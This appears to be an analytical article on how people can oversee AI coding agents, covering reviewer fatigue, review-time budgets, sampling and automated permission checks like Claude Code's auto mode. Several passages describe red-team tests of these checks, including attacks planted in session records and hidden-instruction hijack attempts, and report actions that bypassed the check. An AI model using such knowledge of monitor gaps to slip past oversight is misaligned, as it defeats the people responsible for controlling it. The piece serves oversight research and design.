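| Reviews before tiring | Share of actions sent to reviewer, best policy | Danger let through, best policy | Danger let through, asking about everything |
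|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking the reviewer about every action let more dangerous actions through than the best policy did. With a capacity of 25, it let through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions. Under the best policy, the guard allowed some dangerous actions to run unchecked, but the reviewer was less tired when judging the others.

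Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, so the model can't show whether a break would work better than sending fewer actions.

The result also depends on the guard picking out dangerous actions better than chance. If it chose at random, asking the reviewer about every action would catch the most, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. The benefit comes from removing harmless actions so the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones sooner. Yan's participants did no better when an AI model approved the routine actions first, though their task was probably too short to tire anyone.

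## Which kinds of oversight the numbers allow

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 an hour. This is not especially fast, since Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt and its median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If an overseer needs 30 seconds to read each action carefully, an hour of the agent's work takes three hours to approve. Keeping up would take three people reading without a break.

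An overseer who reads less needs less time but may never see the action that matters. Suppose one of the 360 actions is bad. The chance of catching it is

share of bad actions the overseer sees × detection rate.

### Six budgets for an hour of an agent's work

For single actions, the table assumes that people catch 75% of unsafe actions, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about that share when they had the best prompt, which took them 33 seconds to answer. For plans and results, the table treats the 360 actions as six jobs, because the median session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed had 59 actions. It assumes that reviewing one result takes four minutes and catches 54% of faults, roughly as in the trace-review experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. No one appears to have measured how many bad actions people catch by reading plans, so the figures for plans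 are guesses.

| Arrangement | What the overseer reads | Human minutes | Chance of catching the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 360 actions | 180 | 75% |
| Sample 10% | 36 actions | 18 | 7.5% |
| Review irreversible actions | 3 actions | 1.5 | 75% if it is irreversible, otherwise zero |
| Approve plans | 6 plans, 2 minutes each | 12 | 38%, if half of bad actions show in the plan |
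| Review outcomes | 6 results, 4 minutes each | 24 | 54% if it affects the result, but only afterwards |
| Slow the agent to 120 actions an hour | 360 actions over three hours | 180 | 75% |

The detection rates are optimistic, because they come from people who knew that their task was to judge the agent and that faults were common. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, requiring approval for every action would catch the bad action 14% of the time, and sampling would catch it 1.4% of the time. At 30 seconds per action, an overseer would reach the fiftieth prompt after 25 minutes, and testers who had answered that many prompts caught about 5%.

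Having a person approve every action also slows the agent down. If the agent waits for each answer from a single overseer, an hour of its work takes four hours.

The figure of three irreversible actions an hour comes from Anthropic, which had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. With so few, an overseer could spend five minutes on each and check an attachment's contents as well as its recipient. That would take 15 minutes an hour and might raise the detection rate. But the share of irreversible actions varies widely between agents. If a fifth of an agent's actions were emails to customers, the overseer would have 72 to read each hour.

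This arrangement provides no check on reversible harm that nobody notices, such as code that ignores refunds. It also depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Reid and colleagues point out that a company loses access to controls as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents, so a step that is easy to undo in-house may be permanent elsewhere.

Plan approval lets the overseer change the agent's course before it acts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can edit the whole plan first and still intervene later. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. An overseer who only approves the plan doesn't see where the agent departs from it or carries out a sensible step badly. But the table leaves out any bad actions that planning prevents, and preventing them may be the main benefit of planning.

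Outcome review happens too late to prevent a harmful action. It can also miss actions that leave no sign in the result, such as copying customer records to the wrong place while producing a correct report.

Slowing the agent lets one person read all 360 actions, but it doesn't reduce the total time spent reading. Even at 120 actions an hour, that person would have no time to rest. Drone operators did worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the overseer at 70% would mean 84 actions an hour, and the agent would need more than four hours to do one hour's work.

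These budgets also limit how many agents one person can run (fan-out). Anthropic's interactive agents work six hours for every hour an employee works, which leaves at most ten minutes of human time per agent hour. If each agent took 360 actions an hour, an employee who did nothing but oversee them would have time to review irreversible actions or a 5% sample, but not every plan or every outcome.

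### Sampling finds habits better than accidents

A 10% sample will probably miss a single bad action, but it works better against a mistake that the agent keeps making. If the agent makes the mistake *k* times, and the overseer reads a random share *s* of the actions with detection rate *d*, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*.

With a 10% sample and a 75% detection rate, an overseer has a 54% chance of catching a repeated mistake at least once if the agent makes it ten times, and a 90% chance if the agent makes it thirty times. With the testers' detection rate, the agent would have to make the mistake about 50 times before the overseer had an even chance of catching it. The formula assumes that the overseer has an independent chance of catching the mistake each time, but someone who doesn't understand the fault may miss it every time.

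Finding no bad actions in a sample is weaker reassurance than it seems. In a 40-hour week the agent would take 14,400 actions, and reading a tenth of them would take 12 hours. If the overseer found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.28% of all the actions were bad, which could still mean one bad action an hour.

The overseer also has to choose between reviewing scattered actions and reviewing a continuous stretch. Reading 36 consecutive actions takes no longer than reading 36 scattered ones, and probably takes less time, because each action helps explain the next. But if an agent's errors come in bursts, a continuous stretch may contain a whole burst or none of it.

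### When an automated check reads first

An automated check can pick out the actions most worth reading. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a check that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code had auto mode. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In the example, the overseer would then read 36 actions in 18 minutes, the same as with a random 10% sample. But if the check sent the overseer 89% of bad actions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check blocked, the overseer's chance of catching the bad one would be 67% instead of 7.5%.

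If the check blocked every action it flagged, it would stop 89% of the dangerous commands without using any human time. If it instead asked someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers to approve each one, it would stop only 12%. People may look harder at an action that a check has flagged, but most of the 36 flagged actions would still be harmless.

Auto mode mainly blocks actions, and the agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

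Cursor uses an automated check too, and Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give approval fatigue as a reason.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions and gave the overseer no reason to review the rest.

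Some users therefore keep a few decisions for themselves. An engineer at Gusto still verifies every action when an agent works on live cloud systems. The engineer at Nuro reads each code review before the agent sends it to a colleague, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, but it also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

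### Checking the check

An overseer could test an automated check by reading a sample of the actions it lets through, but this is very slow when misses are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and the check misses 11% of those. An overseer who catches 75% of the bad actions they read would have to read about 12,000 actions on average to find one miss, which would take 100 hours.

Planting dangerous actions is much quicker because the tester already knows which actions are dangerous. About 150 planted actions would be enough to measure an 11% miss rate to within five percentage points. The result would apply only to dangers similar to the planted ones, so it helps if someone other than the developer chooses what to plant.

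Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the check with attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks that got through, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

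In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted almost all of the attacks themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode's check added.

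Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently of Anthropic. They wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear permitted scope or level of risk, and examined 253 actions that changed something. The miss rate was significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because some file edits never went through the check. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate for ordinary work may be lower. Still, an audit of the check's decisions alone would overlook any actions that bypass it.

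### Redesigned agents, flexible rules or slower work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies build and deploy agents in ways that make oversight worse. People who leave work to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of the details, so they are least prepared when the agent fails. Training could add to the problem if developers treat approval as a sign of success, because a tired overseer's quick approvals would then reward confident plans that are easy to skim.

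They want developers to design agents around the overseer's needs. An agent might group related changes into one review or ask the overseer for an opinion before showing its own recommendation. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Passi and Singh similarly want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to each user.

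Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorise its actions. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They dispute that better displays will solve the problem, because a display can't cure tiredness or make up for missing expertise. They accept that people may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

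Fatigue is only part of the problem, since Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much time their remedies would take. Grouping actions could save time, while rotation and unaided practice would take more. Planting known errors, which they also propose, seems to need little time. An overseer could judge 20 planted actions in ten minutes, which would measure a 75% detection rate to within about 19 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it would easily distinguish a careful overseer from one who catches 14%.

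Anthropic agrees that repeated approvals wear people down. In its February study, it argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the focus should instead be on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene. RISE, a Swedish research institute, likewise says that people should be able to step in at the right level and time instead of approving every small step.

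The budget supports the point about friction, and the tester study supports the doubt about safety. However, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught far more with informative prompts, so part of the problem is how companies design prompts. Anthropic also relies on experienced users approving less and interrupting more, which shows what they prefer rather than what is safe. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test it. A regulator would struggle to enforce a rule that someone be "in a position" to intervene without deciding how much time and information that person needs.

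Others would limit agents to a pace people can follow. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, advises developers to limit the code an agent writes each day to what they can review, and to write the overall design by hand. A person working alone can add only a limited number of mistakes a day, and usually feels their effects in time to fix them. A group of agents can add small mistakes much faster, until the program is too tangled for anyone to change safely. Zechner doubts that agents could then repair it, because they miss more of the relevant code as a program grows.

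On the example's figures, a developer with one hour a day for review could let the agent take 120 actions a day, or run for 20 minutes. Zechner admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he doesn't want the same limit for all work. He is happy to give agents self-contained jobs whose results they can measure, as long as the work isn't critical and a person makes the final check.

*Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) also varies the pace by the type of code, letting agents go fast on routine code and tests, slower on business logic, and slowest on a program's core or new designs. Suppose 10% of the 360 actions affected core code and 20% affected business logic. An overseer would need 36 minutes to read all of the core actions and half of the business logic ones. The overseer would read none of the other 70%, and so would miss a dangerous command hidden in a routine test.

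In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. Requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame from the institution to the overseer. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

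Green wrote about government algorithms, but the same problem could arise with agents. One person clicking "approve" every ten seconds would satisfy a rule that a human approve all 360 actions in the example. Green's alternative requires evidence that hardly exists for agents, so applying it strictly could delay useful systems. But a large organisation could afford to gather that evidence. The trial described earlier would cost about $72,000, plus the researchers' time and software, to measure detection for one kind of work.

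### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. Under amendments adopted in 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not an ordinary coding agent.

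*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, maximum workload or minimum detection rate. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

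The Act also addresses the tendency to over-rely on AI, which it calls automation bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of this bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). This is a much weaker requirement than a minimum detection rate, because overseers could learn about over-reliance in training and still miss as many faults as before.

Companies can't avoid the Act's requirements just by adding an approval button. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could include more specific standards.

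Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It acknowledges that the volume often makes this impossible. Following this advice for every command an agent runs would require three overseers in the example. But AESIA illustrates the advice with decisions about an insulin dose and a family's welfare payment, each of which may involve many smaller steps. Validating only those final decisions would be closer to reviewing irreversible actions than to approving everything.

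AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice them. The system might, for example, propose an unsuitable insulin dose, which the doctor must reject and correct. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error could lead to an actual mistake in real use. The guidance sets no pass mark for the test and no limit on how many doses one doctor may have to validate in a day.
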